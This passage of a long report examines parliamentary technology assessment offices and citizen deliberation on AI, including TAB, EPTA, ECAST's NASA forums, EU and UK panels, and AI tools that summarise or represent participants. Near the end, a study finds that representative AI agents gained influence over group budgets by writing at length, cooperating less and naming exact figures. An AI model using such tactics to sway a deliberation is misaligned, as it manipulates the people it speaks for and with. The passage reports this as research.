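TAB sets out policy options that allow for this uncertainty. The EU could require every maker of synthetic DNA to run security checks on its orders and customers. Developers could control access to the most powerful biological design models, although TAB warns that this might hold back medical research and the development of countermeasures. A panel of experts could follow an "if-then" strategy, in which the authorities tighten or relax the rules as new findings come in, the kind of correctable decision Collingridge favoured. The government could also work with AI companies to detect malicious users.

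TAB's *AI and biotechnology* (2026) recommends continuous monitoring of the field. This departs slightly from TAB's rule of offering options without recommending any, though few people would object to monitoring.

### Shared and shorter work

The European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), founded in 1990, links the offices. TAB, OPECST, Rathenau and POST were among its founding members, as was STOA, the European Parliament's own panel. GAO is an associate. The members hold an annual conference and sometimes write a joint report.

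For EPTA's joint report *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024), nineteen members and associates from Europe, the US and Japan each examined the same three topics for their own country or region: AI in political campaigns and public debate, AI in parliaments and public services, and democratic control of AI. The Norwegian Board of Technology coordinated the work and summarised the differences between national policies. EPTA arranged for representatives of 27 parliaments to discuss the report in Oslo in October 2024. A single office could not easily have made this comparison, which gives members of parliament a starting point for learning how other countries handle AI in elections.

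Offices also reuse one another's knowledge, which gives a small parliament a cheap way to get advice. ÖAW-ITA's *Generative Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) is a six-page brief on generative AI for the Austrian parliament. Technology assessors at the Austrian Academy of Sciences wrote it with ITAS, the institute that runs TAB, one month after Albrecht's study appeared, and updated it in November 2024.

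TAB's more recent work mostly concerns particular uses of AI. Its activity report for 2024 and 2025 (TAB, 2026) lists a short study of deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or sound made with AI. The study covers possible gaps in the law and ways the state, civil society and technical measures could counter misuse. Another study, on public employers that analyse data about their staff, finds that they would need to use transparent criteria and involve staff councils early to avoid discrimination and win acceptance. Projects on AI in education and in local electricity networks were still under way. In November 2026 TAB added a set of topic briefs, including one on AI-assisted simultaneous interpreting.

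### Systems or only their uses

TAB has not reported testing a frontier AI system in any of these studies. The ChatGPT study is the closest in subject because it covers one named product, but Albrecht worked from published material and conversations with colleagues. For the biological weapons report, TAB relied on experiments run by others. According to the project description, TAB's analysis would, as usual, use publicly available knowledge, supplemented by written papers from experts. The three topics of the joint EPTA report concern uses of AI and its governance, not the capabilities of a particular model.

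TAB's staff formed a working group to try out generative AI tools in their own research, and TAB has published guidelines for using them. This teaches staff where such tools make mistakes. But like any other customer, they cannot see what the developer found in its tests before release or what the model would do without its safeguards.

Public knowledge is enough to answer many questions. For example, whether schools should change their examinations depends on what pupils can do with the chatbots they already have, and TAB can study that as well as anyone. But someone has to test an unreleased model to find out whether it would help an experienced biologist make a pathogen, and a European office that works from public knowledge has to wait until the developer or a government testing institute publishes the result.

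### Influence on decisions

Grunwald gives three cases in which a TAB report led fairly directly to action. In one, after a study of nanotechnology, the Bundestag called on the government in 2003 to fund research into whether nanomaterials are toxic. In another, a study found that a long power cut would kill many people within days. This led to a critical review of civil protection and to measures to improve it.

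In the third case, the German Christian Democrats passed TAB's report on the twice-yearly clock change to the European Parliament through their party family there. Grunwald writes that the report led in 2019 to the abolition of summer time, on condition that the member states could agree on a common schedule.

The nanotechnology case is the most convincing of the three, because the research committee that received the study also initiated the demand to the government. It is hard to say how much one German report contributed to the European Parliament's decision about the clocks. All three accounts come from the head of TAB, who has an obvious interest in its reputation, though he also says that most of its studies have no such direct effect.

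TAB's influence is more often indirect. When a technology is new, the parties often have no position on it yet, and they use TAB's reports to form one. Members have drawn on the reports in plenary debates, for instance on food waste and data mining. Ministries and funding agencies read them too. This influence is hard to measure because members rarely say when a report has changed their minds. TAB instead counts activities, such as its six presentations of results to committees in 2023.

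None of Grunwald's three direct cases concerns AI. For AI, there is evidence only that the Bundestag has discussed the work in public. The research committee ordered the ChatGPT study as the basis for a public meeting, and members questioned experts about the biological weapons report on the day the committee approved it. Specialist media covered that report, so a study can attract attention when its subject is alarming enough. However, nobody was required to respond to either study, and neither gave the Bundestag any power over an AI company.

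TAB's influence may be easier to judge from the options on synthetic DNA than from most others. One option is for Germany to support mandatory checks in the planned European Biotech Act, and the public will be able to see whether it does.

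## How citizen deliberation networks work

Parliamentary assessment offices mostly take their evidence from experts and organised interests. The Danish Board of Technology, one of the oldest of these offices, also brought lay citizens into the assessment. *Designing Participatory Technology Assessments* (Kaplan, Farooque and colleagues, 2021) dates the Board's first experiments with the consensus conference to the late 1980s. In a consensus conference, about a dozen lay people spend a couple of weekends learning about a subject and deciding what to ask. They then question experts in front of an audience and write a report together, seeking conclusions they can all accept. The panel has unusual control over the agenda because it writes the questions. Similar experiments followed in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom in the early 1990s.

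### How the Danish board lost its public funding

The first Danish board was set up in 1986 for a limited period. A 1995 Act replaced it with a board that had no time limit and was required to favour methods that involve the public directly. A chair and ten members decided what to study. The research minister picked the chair and three members, while trade unions, employers, local authorities and similar bodies nominated the rest. Parliament and the government could suggest topics but not impose them, and members of parliament could not sit on the board.

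This gave the Danish board more freedom than the German office has, but may also have left it with few defenders. The bill that repealed the 1995 Act, *Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (Folketinget, the Danish parliament, 2012), describes the board's closure. On 15 November 2011 all the parties in parliament agreed to add 300 million Danish kroner to the national research reserve. They paid for this partly by ending the board's grant, which was 10.5 million kroner that year. The saving covered about 3 percent of the increase.

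Three days later, the heads of Europe's parliamentary assessment offices protested in an open letter that credited the board with a leading role in citizen deliberation (EPTA, 2011). The minister still introduced the repeal bill in February 2012. The Danish parties agreed unanimously to the closure, whereas a new Republican majority had closed OTA, so staying out of party politics is not enough to protect an assessment office.

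A non-profit foundation took over the board's name and work in June 2012. EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* puts its expected turnover at about 9 million kroner (1.2 million euros), nearly as much as the old grant. But the foundation must find a funder for each project, and EPTA calls it crucial that outside money not compromise the foundation's independence. Even if clients never interfere with findings, a subject that no client wants examined may never get a panel.

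### An American network and its first project

The Expert and Citizen Assessment of Science and Technology network (ECAST) began in 2010. According to ECAST's *History*, the founders presented it in Washington that April, together with a report by Richard Sclove on how to reinvent technology assessment. There were five founding partners:

- the Consortium for Science, Policy & Outcomes (CSPO) at Arizona State University
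- the Museum of Science in Boston
- SciStarter, which recruits volunteers for scientific research
- the Loka Institute, which wants the public to have more say over science
- the science and technology programme of the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a nonpartisan think tank

Sclove's report argued that this work belonged in Congress, inside a revived OTA, but warned that large bureaucracies rarely innovate unless there is a national crisis or the parties happen to agree. A network could start without an Act of Congress. It also combined skills that no single partner had. Universities can analyse results, museums can explain science to lay people, and policy groups know who is about to make a decision.

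The network costs little compared with a public office. Kaplan and her co-authors, who are members of ECAST, count 40 deliberations in 18 American cities during its first decade, with about 2,100 participants. Public bodies and foundations gave it a little over $3 million in the last five of those years, or about $600,000 a year. OTA spent $22 million a year at its peak, although it covered far more subjects.

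ECAST's first project was the American part of World Wide Views on Biodiversity, in which citizens of 25 countries discussed the same questions on 15 September 2012. The Danish board, by then a foundation, designed the event, trained the organisers and supplied the materials. The organisers put their results online the same day, in time for a United Nations conference on biodiversity the following month. The four American meetings drew 277 people. CSPO organised four more in 2015 for World Wide Views on Climate and Energy.

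Asking everyone the same questions makes countries easy to compare. But participants in 2012 could only choose among answers written by experts and interest groups. ECAST decided afterwards to let people give reasons in their own words, pay them a stipend, and involve policymakers from the start.

### The three phases

ECAST's present method has three phases, and lay people take part in two of them.

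| Phase | Lay citizens | Experts and interest groups | ECAST's organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem framing | Discuss their hopes and concerns in focus groups of 15 to 20, in two or three places | Advise on what the panels should discuss and need to know; a committee checks the briefings | Review the research, write the questions and briefings, hold a small trial |
| Deliberation | Learn, discuss and vote for a day, with 80 to 100 people at each site | Answer questions in some projects, at a distance | Recruit the panels, host the day, put a facilitator at each table |
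| Results and integration | No part in the analysis | Hear early results at a workshop and suggest what to analyse further | Analyse votes, written reasons and observers' notes; brief decision-makers |

The focus groups meet for a full day or two half-days. At first the organisers give participants almost no background and ask about the wider subject. For driverless cars, they started with transport in general. Later they introduce issues from the research that nobody in the group has raised. ECAST can then compare the two discussions to see how much the experts' framing changes what people worry about.

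Each panel member receives an information packet two weeks before the main event and is usually paid $100 for attending, which comes to about $10,000 for a panel of 100. At the event, people sit at tables of six to eight. In each session they watch a short video, discuss the topic, do a group exercise and fill in individual worksheets. Cards on the table summarise the views of people with a stake in the issue. When a project has several sites, they all hold the same sessions, except that in some projects one session covers a local issue.

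ECAST collects more material than it can analyse in the time available, so someone has to choose what to leave out. Experts and interest groups advise on that choice, but the panel does not. Members of a consensus conference write their own report, so they decide which conclusions matter most.

### The forums on NASA's asteroid mission

ECAST's first independent project came before parts of this method existed, including the focus groups and the workshop on early results. In July 2013 NASA, the US space agency, asked outsiders for ideas about its Asteroid Initiative, and ECAST proposed citizen forums. NASA provided experts and background material and helped to design the events. Tomblin, Worthington and colleagues (2015), in *Informing NASA's Asteroid Initiative*, record that the project ran for 15 months from April 2014. Forums took place in Phoenix on 8 November 2014, with 98 people, and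 in Boston a week later, with 88. (The report's tables of participants list 96 and 87.)

Participants spent the morning on asteroids that might hit the Earth. When asked how NASA should look for them, 88 percent chose satellites over the existing telescopes or a larger network on the ground. Participants then went through ten scenarios for dealing with an approaching asteroid. A nuclear explosion was the most common choice overall, though many accepted it only when the asteroid threatened a continent or the whole planet.

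After lunch they discussed a decision that NASA was about to make. It wanted to put either a small asteroid or a boulder from a larger one into orbit around the moon, where astronauts could study it. Option A was to capture a whole asteroid, about 10 metres across, in an inflatable bag. Option B was to use a spacecraft's robotic arms to lift a boulder off a much larger asteroid. NASA expected either option to cost less than $1.25 billion. Option A might bring back a bigger sample, but Option B gave NASA more certainty about what it would collect, and the briefing presented it as more useful for defending the Earth.

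The session lasted an hour. Participants watched a video, talked for 15 minutes, and spent another 10 writing a recommendation together at their tables before voting individually. They could send technical questions to NASA's specialists through a website, and the answers appeared on a screen for everyone to read.

Option B won 76 percent of the 179 individual votes, including 91 percent in Boston and 62 percent in Phoenix. All 12 Boston tables recommended Option B. In Phoenix, nine tables recommended it, four preferred Option A, and two could not agree because some members wanted to leave exploration to private industry.

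### What NASA did with the results

On 1 December 2014, ECAST sent NASA an interim report on this vote. NASA chose Option B early in 2015 (ASU News, *ASU-led partnership engages citizens in NASA's Asteroid Initiative*, 2015). NASA cancelled the mission in 2017, before launch.

Kaplan and her co-authors report that NASA considered the forums' results, and they acknowledge that many technical factors also went into the decision. They overstate the participants' preference by calling it nearly unanimous, which was true only in Boston. The match between the vote and NASA's choice is weak evidence of influence, because a random pick between the two options would have matched NASA's choice half the time.

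The evidence on planetary defence is somewhat better. At a public event in March 2018, a NASA official said that participants' strong interest in the subject had influenced the creation of the agency's planetary defence office. But NASA's interest was already growing. Brookings' *NASA considers public values in its Asteroid Initiative* puts the agency's budget for finding near-Earth objects at about $20 million in 2012 and $40 million in 2014, with $50 million requested for the next year. The forums probably strengthened the position of people inside NASA who already wanted such an office.

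NASA's timetable also affected the quality of the forums. When officials saw that the results could inform the choice between the two options, ECAST cut its preparation from six months to five. Tomblin and colleagues think an extra month of testing would have prevented some of the confusion they saw at the tables. They accepted the shorter preparation because the panel's views would otherwise have arrived too late to influence the decision.

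### What a panel of 12 or 100 can represent

Suppose that a group makes up 10 percent of the population and that organisers pick a panel entirely at random. Each seat has a 90 percent chance of going to somebody outside the group. The chance that all the seats do so is 0.9 multiplied by itself once for every seat:

- With 12 seats, 0.9¹² is about 0.28, so the panel has a 28 percent chance of including nobody from the group.
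- With 100 seats, 0.9¹⁰⁰ is about 0.00003, or roughly 1 in 38,000.

Panel size also affects how far one can trust a percentage. The usual 95 percent margin of error for a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a share near 50 percent, the margin is about 10 percentage points with 100 people and about 28 with 12. If half the population supports a proposal, a random panel of 12 could easily have three supporters or nine. A consensus conference of that size can produce good arguments, but its vote count is a very poor estimate of public opinion.

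A large panel solves less of the problem than these figures suggest, because people talk at small tables. At a table of seven, the chance of having nobody from the 10 percent group is 0.9⁷, or 48 percent. Even if a panel of a hundred includes ten members of the group, nearly half the tables will discuss the issue without them. People at the same table also influence one another, so their votes are less informative than the same number of independent answers, and the margin of error after a discussion is wider than the formula gives. In Phoenix, all the votes against NASA's step-by-step plan for reaching Mars came from two tables.

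Organisers can reduce luck through stratified selection. They decide in advance how many seats each group gets, then draw names within each group. A group that makes up a tenth of the population gets ten seats out of 100 every time. This works only for characteristics the organisers have thought to include, and only if enough people from each group are willing to come.

The NASA forums used a looser version. ECAST advertised for volunteers, received 286 applications in Phoenix and 180 in Boston, and gave preference to applicants from groups that were short of people. Tomblin and colleagues published the results in unusual detail:

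| | Arizona population | Phoenix applicants | Phoenix panel | Massachusetts population | Boston applicants | Boston panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 29.7% | 18.5% | 35.4% | 9.6% | 14.8% | 9.2% |
| Aged 65 or over | 18.6% | 4.9% | 11.5% | 17.7% | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| No high-school diploma | 14.6% | 1.0% | 3.1% | 10.9% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| Graduate degree | 9.7% | 13.3% | 13.5% | 16.8% | 21.7% | 35.6% |

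In Phoenix, ECAST's selection of panelists more than made up for the shortage of Hispanic applicants, but it could do little about the shortage of applicants without a diploma. Only about three of the 286 applicants (1 percent) had no diploma, and so did three of the panelists (3.1 percent). ECAST apparently gave a seat to every applicant without a diploma, and the panel still had far too few. In Boston, ECAST tried to raise the share of older people, but it was even lower on the panel than among the applicants.

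ECAST asked applicants about their political views but did not try to correct for imbalances in them. In the national poll that Tomblin and colleagues use for comparison, 40 percent of Americans called themselves conservative or very conservative, compared with 15 percent of the Phoenix panel and 8 percent of the Boston panel. People who volunteer for a Saturday discussion about asteroids probably also differ from their neighbours in ways that application forms don't record.

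ECAST does not claim that its panels are statistically representative. It wants a wide range of people and reasons, and a panel with too many graduates can still be useful for that, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on how many people make it. But it would be wrong to report the 76 percent for Option B as the view of the American public. The figure is misleading even as a summary of the two panels, because it averages two cities that disagreed, and a third city might have changed it considerably.

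### Who frames the question

Keith Cowing, a former NASA employee who runs the website NASA Watch, attacked the project in *NASA Pays For Decision Making Advice On A Decision It Already Made* (Cowing, 2015) when ECAST published its results. His main complaint was that the results had arrived too late, though he then added an update conceding that NASA had received some of them before it chose. His other complaint is more convincing. Participants had learned about the mission from much the same information as NASA's own managers used, while Congress and many planetary scientists doubted that NASA should fly it at all. The ballot offered Option A and Option B, with no way to reject both.

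In the survey afterwards, participants mostly agreed that the information was unbiased, although this was one of the two weakest results among 25 questions about the event. One participant remarked that NASA wanted them to choose Option B. Such surveys can reveal clumsy persuasion, but they are poor at detecting omissions, because people don't notice that an argument is missing if they have never heard it.

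Framing can unintentionally change people's answers. The organisers asked twice that morning who should lead the defence against asteroids. Participants preferred an international partnership led by the United States after the session on detection, but most often chose an international consortium with NASA as a member after they had considered nuclear explosions. Of the 27 written comments about who should lead, 26 concerned nuclear weapons. Both answers were reasonable, but an official who wanted support for American leadership could have got it by asking only once, before the nuclear scenarios.

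ECAST has since changed its method to limit this power. In 2017 it held open discussions about driverless cars with 23 people in Baltimore and in Cumberland, a small city in rural Maryland. Participants raised many of the issues that ECAST had found in the research, along with some new ones, but their priorities differed from the experts', so the network began holding focus groups before writing its questions. In later projects on driverless vehicles and on reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth, it also let participants say that the work should not go ahead. These are improvements, but the organisers still decide what goes into the briefing.

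### Independence and the right to be heard

Having several funders has helped ECAST survive. It had designed and scheduled five forums on nuclear waste for the US Department of Energy, but the project ended when a new administration took office in 2017. The network continued with funding from foundations and local governments. The Danish board relied on a single grant and ceased to exist as a public institution when that grant ended.

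Because the ECAST network doesn't belong to any institution, nobody is obliged to consider its results. In early 2017, Harvard scientists planning a field experiment on reflecting sunlight asked ECAST to hold a deliberation about it. ECAST was wary of helping to win public acceptance for a disputed experiment, so it found a foundation to pay for broader forums on how to govern such research. Kaplan and her co-authors think this made the results more legitimate, but they admit that they could not trace any effect on a decision within a similar period. ECAST and its museum partners also held forums in eight cities for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, on preparing for floods, heat and other hazards. Some local planners used the results, but many did not.

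The results had more effect when decision-makers had helped run the forum. A regional transport council in Buffalo, New York, hosted a local deliberation on driverless vehicles and used it in its own planning. NASA was even more closely involved, but it also had the most control over the questions, and Kaplan and her co-authors concede that its priorities made the framing too narrow.

A law could ease this conflict by requiring an agency to reply in public to a panel it does not control. Denmark had part of this arrangement, as the 1995 Act required the board to report to parliament every year but did not require anyone to respond. ECAST has no such reporting requirement and cannot demand documents, so its panels learn only what the experts and sponsors choose to share. NASA had good reason to be open about a mission it hoped the public would like, but an AI developer might be much less willing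 to show a citizens' panel the test results for an unreleased model.

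## What citizens' panels on AI have achieved

The main citizens' panels on AI have produced many recommendations, but there is little sign that these changed any decision about a frontier system. Governments have mostly asked lay people about AI in general, and companies have asked them how chatbots should behave.

### Two European panels

Between February and April 2023 the European Commission held a citizens' panel on virtual worlds, the computer-generated spaces that Meta and other companies were promoting as the metaverse. The Commission's contractors included the Danish Board of Technology, by then a foundation, and the consultancy Missions Publiques, which ran a similar Belgian panel on AI a year later. Petit and Oleart (2026) observed every weekend of both panels and describe them in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*.

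The European Commission brought together 150 people from across the EU for three weekends, two in Brussels and one online. It asked them what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds", which left no room to answer that the EU should spend its money on something else. The participants voted on 23 recommendations. More than a quarter concerned research, innovation and the labour market, one mentioned binding legislation, and one mentioned penalties for companies.

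In July 2023 the Commission published its strategy for virtual worlds. According to Petit and Oleart, the strategy acknowledged the panel but mostly kept the recommendations separate, citing them on particular points or where they supported the Commission's arguments. In February 2024, participants could attend an online event to hear what had happened to their work.

The Belgian panel met in early 2024, while Belgium held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU. The foreign ministry invited 60 Belgians to Brussels for three weekends. It asked them how they saw AI's further development in Europe, what risks and opportunities this brought, and what public and private bodies should focus on over the next five years. The working groups covered themes such as health, work, education, the media and defence, so they talked mainly about where people use AI and much less about how developers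 test their most capable models.

The panel produced nine messages, and a ministry official promised to pass them on to politicians. The panel came too late to shape the main lines of the AI Act, the EU's principal law on AI, because the EU institutions had agreed on it in December 2023. The ministry hoped instead to inspire the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, which national leaders adopted two months after the panel's last weekend. The organisers also called the panel a "message to society", which Petit and Oleart take as a strong hint that it was not designed to change a particular policy.

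Both panels had trouble informing their participants well. At the first weekend on virtual worlds, experts answered the participants' questions only at the end, after the groups had recorded their first ideas. An improvisational theatre troupe also gave comic answers to the same questions. A manager from the carmaker Renault later spoke as an expert, and the organisers showed his company's promotional video without critical comment. In the last working session, one participant still had to ask what the metaverse was.

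The Belgian organisers gave participants no briefing at the start and avoided defining AI. They drew their 40 or more experts largely from research, consulting and business, and included no trade unions or digital-rights groups. When participants were more critical of AI than expected, the organisers changed their choice of experts for the final weekend to restore balance. Organisers may reasonably add a missing point of view, but Petit and Oleart had heard no outright criticism of AI from the earlier experts, so the change looks like an attempt to correct the participants.

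### The UK summit and the figure of 100,000

In November 2023 the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Connected by Data, a campaign group, brought 11 members of the public to the AI Fringe, a series of events held alongside the summit. This People's Panel on AI followed the debates for several days and made its own recommendations. Because the summit was mainly about frontier AI, the panel dealt with the subject more directly than either of the European panels did. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Perspectives from the AI Fringe 2023* includes a chapter on the panel's views, as it does for industry, but no minister had to respond to them.

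Weinberg (2026) describes a much larger exercise, but it may never have taken place. According to *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, AI tools processed answers from over 100,000 respondents to a government consultation for the summit. The paper also reports that the results directly informed the discussions and contributed to the Bletchley Declaration, which the participating countries signed.

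The government's own account doesn't support this. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a summary of the preparations, describes 24 events and contact with "hundreds of individuals, businesses and society organisations", plus many more through online question-and-answer sessions, but doesn't mention any analysis by AI. In City AM's *Why the next part of the Government’s AI safety plan should be citizen engagement*, a member of the House of Lords who had questioned the minister for AI wrote that sessions on X and LinkedIn were the only part open to the public.

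Other exercises from that year don't explain the figure of 100,000 either. The UK Government received 409 responses to its consultation on regulating AI. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body, commissioned an opinion poll in nine countries before the summit, but a poll records existing opinions without giving people a chance to learn or discuss. The claim remains unconfirmed. "Many more" could in principle cover any number of people, but a government keen to advertise how widely it had consulted would probably have mentioned 100,000.

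The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What do the public think about AI?* (2023), an evidence review from the time of the summit, noted doubts about whether governments could or would take the results of public participation seriously. The handling of the summit did little to remove those doubts.

### What companies have asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, invited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for an AI system, meaning a list of principles that a developer uses to train a model. Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a policy organisation, and used Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote on one another's. Polis groups people who vote alike and identifies statements that win support across the groups. The participants agreed with Anthropic's own constitution on some points and differed on others.

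Anthropic's staff removed duplicates, reworded some of the principles slightly, and used them to train a research model. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic later used one of the principles to train a model that it released. This is a small result, but none of the public panels has had one as definite. The exercise concerned a general-purpose model of the kind that counts as frontier AI, but it covered how the model should behave, not whether to release it. The participants never met or questioned experts, so the exercise was closer to a vote on written proposals than to a citizens' panel.

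In 2023, OpenAI offered ten teams $100,000 each to test ways for the public to help set rules for AI, but it did not promise to follow any of the results. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who advised the programme, has since said that AI companies are a large part of the problem because their incentives conflict with the common good.

In the same year, Meta held a Community Forum on generative AI with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. More than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave towards their users, a question about everyday use. The Stanford lab has since worked with several technology companies on a forum about AI agents. Agents are closer to the frontier, but a company asking customers what they want from an agent is still doing something similar to market research.

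A larger effort began at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, when Missions Publiques and the Stanford lab launched a coalition that aims to have more than 10,000 people around the world deliberate on how to govern AI. That many participants would improve the statistics, but the results would be just as easy to ignore. A smaller programme in Flanders, amai!, addresses that problem better by tying discussion to a budget. It uses citizens' juries and public suggestions to design and fund particular AI projects. However, these projects have narrow purposes, and none of them is a frontier system.

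### How much power the conveners handed over

Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom worked at Meta, devised the Democracy Levels, a six-level scale from L0 to L5 that measures how far an organisation has transferred a decision to a democratic process. They rate Anthropic's exercise at L1 and do not rate any government panel, but their definitions can be applied to the Belgian one. In the table, the L1 entries describe what happened, and the rest show what the other levels would look like.

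| Level | What the public process does | Anthropic's constitution | Belgian panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing, because the organisation decides alone | Staff write the principles | Ministers settle their position without a panel |
| L1 | Informs the decision | Staff edit the public's principles and choose how to use them | Officials set the questions and pass on nine messages |
| L2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the organisation changes or vetoes it under rules set in advance | Anthropic fixes its rules for editing and rejecting principles before the vote | Ministers adopt the panel's text unless a reason listed in advance applies |
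| L3 | Makes a binding decision, as far as it is feasible | Anthropic commits itself to training on the result | Ministers must argue for the panel's text in the Council |
| L4 | Starts automatically under set conditions, and binds | Every new model triggers a vote on its principles | Every proposed EU law on AI triggers a panel |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to use such processes | A citizens' body chooses which rules need a public vote | A citizens' body chooses which AI questions go to a panel |

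Anthropic and the Belgian ministry gave the public equally little power. Each chose the question and could do as it liked with the answer. Anthropic was still closer to L2, because the public had written principles that the company could use in training almost unchanged. The Belgian panel was told to produce broad "visions", which a minister would have had to interpret before adopting.

A process can reach a high level without being democratic. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews what the company removes from its platforms, is at L4 because its rulings on individual posts are binding, but Meta did not design it to represent the public. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also ask whether participants are representative and well informed, whether the organisation can bind itself, and whether outsiders can check that it keeps its commitments. They warn against moving a weak process up the scale.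 For example, if the recommendations of the Commission's panel had been binding, the EU might have had to act on the advice of people who had watched Renault's video and heard no reply to it.

Proponents of public consultation by AI companies argue that government regulation alone is not enough, because companies know more about their own systems, can act faster than legislators, and build systems whose effects extend beyond the reach of any one country's laws. These are good reasons for a company to consult the public while laws are still being developed. But a company that has handed over power voluntarily can usually take it back, and it is most likely to want to when following the public's answer would be expensive.

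### AI that summarises a discussion

Unlike a panel of 100, a group of 100,000 people cannot all talk to one another, and somebody would have to read their written contributions. Organisers therefore use AI to translate the contributions, sort them by theme and summarise them. Some systems also draft a statement for the whole group.

The best-known experiment with such a system is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas and presented in 2024. It works in rounds:

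1. Each member of a small group writes down an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts several statements that the group might accept.
3. Another model predicts how much each member would agree with each draft, and the system uses these predictions to choose among them.
4. The members rate and criticise the statements, and the models use their comments to produce a better version.

In the experiments, participants often preferred the machine's statements to those written by human mediators. This shows that a model can find wording that many people will accept. The result is weaker evidence about deliberation, because the participants never spoke to one another. Someone who changed position after reading the group statement did not have to answer another participant's argument, and may have been swayed only by pleasant wording.

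Summaries can also obscure or omit concerns that few participants raise. Weinberg imagines 10,000 comments on a transport plan, 200 of which concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary tool might put those 200 under a general heading such as "community impact", or leave them out. Because they are only 2 percent of the comments, the summary would still look accurate to anyone who checked a random sample. Weinberg wants organisers to show participants how the software classified their contributions and let them object. That would help people who are willing to check, but he notes that many public bodies lack the staff to examine such tools.

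Similar trouble can arise when members are selected, before discussion begins. Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues (2026) report in *From Efficiency to Deliberation* that an algorithm for selecting members of a global climate assembly excluded people from Pacific island states on grounds of fairness, although few places are more exposed to climate change. At four workshops in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin in 2024, they built in interruptions that made participants stop and question what the AI had produced. These interruptions give up some of the speed that organisers seek from AI.

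*AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) argues that a machine's summary of public comments should guide a decision but never bind anyone. According to the paper, the public has no single will to measure, since what people want depends partly on how they are asked, and designers make further choices when they decide what counts as common ground. This argument also applies to opinion polls and even to elections, as the paper partly acknowledges, yet election results are binding. The difference is that voters know the rules of an election and can recount the ballots, while hardly anyone can retrace how a language model reduced thousands of comments to a page.

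### Agents that speak for absent people

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents that each interview a person and then take part in a discussion on that person's behalf. The researchers suggest that agents could deliberate where people cannot, for example on technical subjects that require long training or on information that a company will not share with the public. All the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, and one also worked at the University of Chicago.

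They recruited Americans online, with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and politics, and analysed the answers of the 746 who completed the study and passed an attention check. The task was to divide a budget among four priorities in AI safety policy. On privacy, for instance, the money could go towards consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, or personal ownership of data. Each person went through three processes in random order, on different topics:

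- In direct discussion, the person debated with four AI agents that played other members of the public.
- With pluralistic agents, an agent interviewed the person and then spoke for them in the same kind of debate.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed the person, read four invented interviews, and wrote the budget without any debate.

Asked to rate their satisfaction from 1 to 10, people gave direct discussion 7.6 on average, pluralistic agents 6.9 and the single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues stress that the agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. The study measured satisfaction in three ways, however, and the 68 percent comes from the one most favourable to the agents. Dividing the agents' advantage over the single AI by that of direct discussion gives the share for each measure:

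| Measure | Advantage of pluralistic agents | Advantage of direct discussion | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Side-by-side comparison of the three | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
| Fairness questionnaire | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

(The advantages are in standardised units, which make different scales comparable.)

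Participants liked being represented by an agent, but most preferred to speak for themselves. They also changed their minds slightly less when an agent spoke for them. Their own budgets moved by an average of 13.9 percentage points, compared with 15.4 in direct discussion. One participant felt that their agent had been "steamrolled".

No discussion in the study included more than one human, so the study cannot show whether agents are a good substitute for a citizens' panel, in which people hear from neighbours whose lives differ from their own. Participants split evenly when the researchers asked them to compare agents with a discussion among humans, but they had not experienced such a discussion in the study.

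A further experiment used invented people to examine whose preferences prevail. In 5,947 simulated discussions, the researchers randomly varied the instructions to each person's agent and compared the final budget with the one that person had wanted. They measured the similarity between the two as 100 − ½ Σ|*p* − *g*|, where *p* is each percentage share the person wanted and *g* is the corresponding share in the group's budget. If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group chooses four equal shares of 25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. Half their sum is 20, so the similarity is 80.

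Agents got results closer to their person's wishes if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less, named exact figures or spoke later. Agents that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on the four other models, and agents on Mistral Large had the least. A wealthy participant could therefore buy a more persuasive representative, and anyone who knew which behaviors worked could tell an agent to write at length and cooperate less. About 80 percent of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation. Limiting how often and how long each agent may speak would remove some of the advantage. Giving everyone the same model would remove more, but a single company would then supply every representative.

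### Participation as public relations

Petit and Oleart call the two European panels "citizenwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They argue that the organisers steered participants towards existing EU policy, which large technology companies had shaped by lobbying, and that officials could then present this policy as the wish of ordinary citizens. Participants in the Belgian panel voiced many worries about AI in their observations, but their final visions focused on European competitiveness, private investment and low taxes.

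The agreement between the panels and EU policy proves little, as Petit and Oleart partly concede. Sixty Belgians may sincerely want Europe to compete with the United States and China. The two researchers are also open critics of this type of panel, they could follow only the French-speaking working groups in Belgium, and they had no comparison panel that heard from trade unions or was allowed to reject the technology. But their criticism does not depend on what the participants really thought. The organisers chose questions that took the technology's development for granted, and in Belgium they changed the experts because of what participants were saying. Both decisions would be troubling even if the panel had demanded strict regulation.

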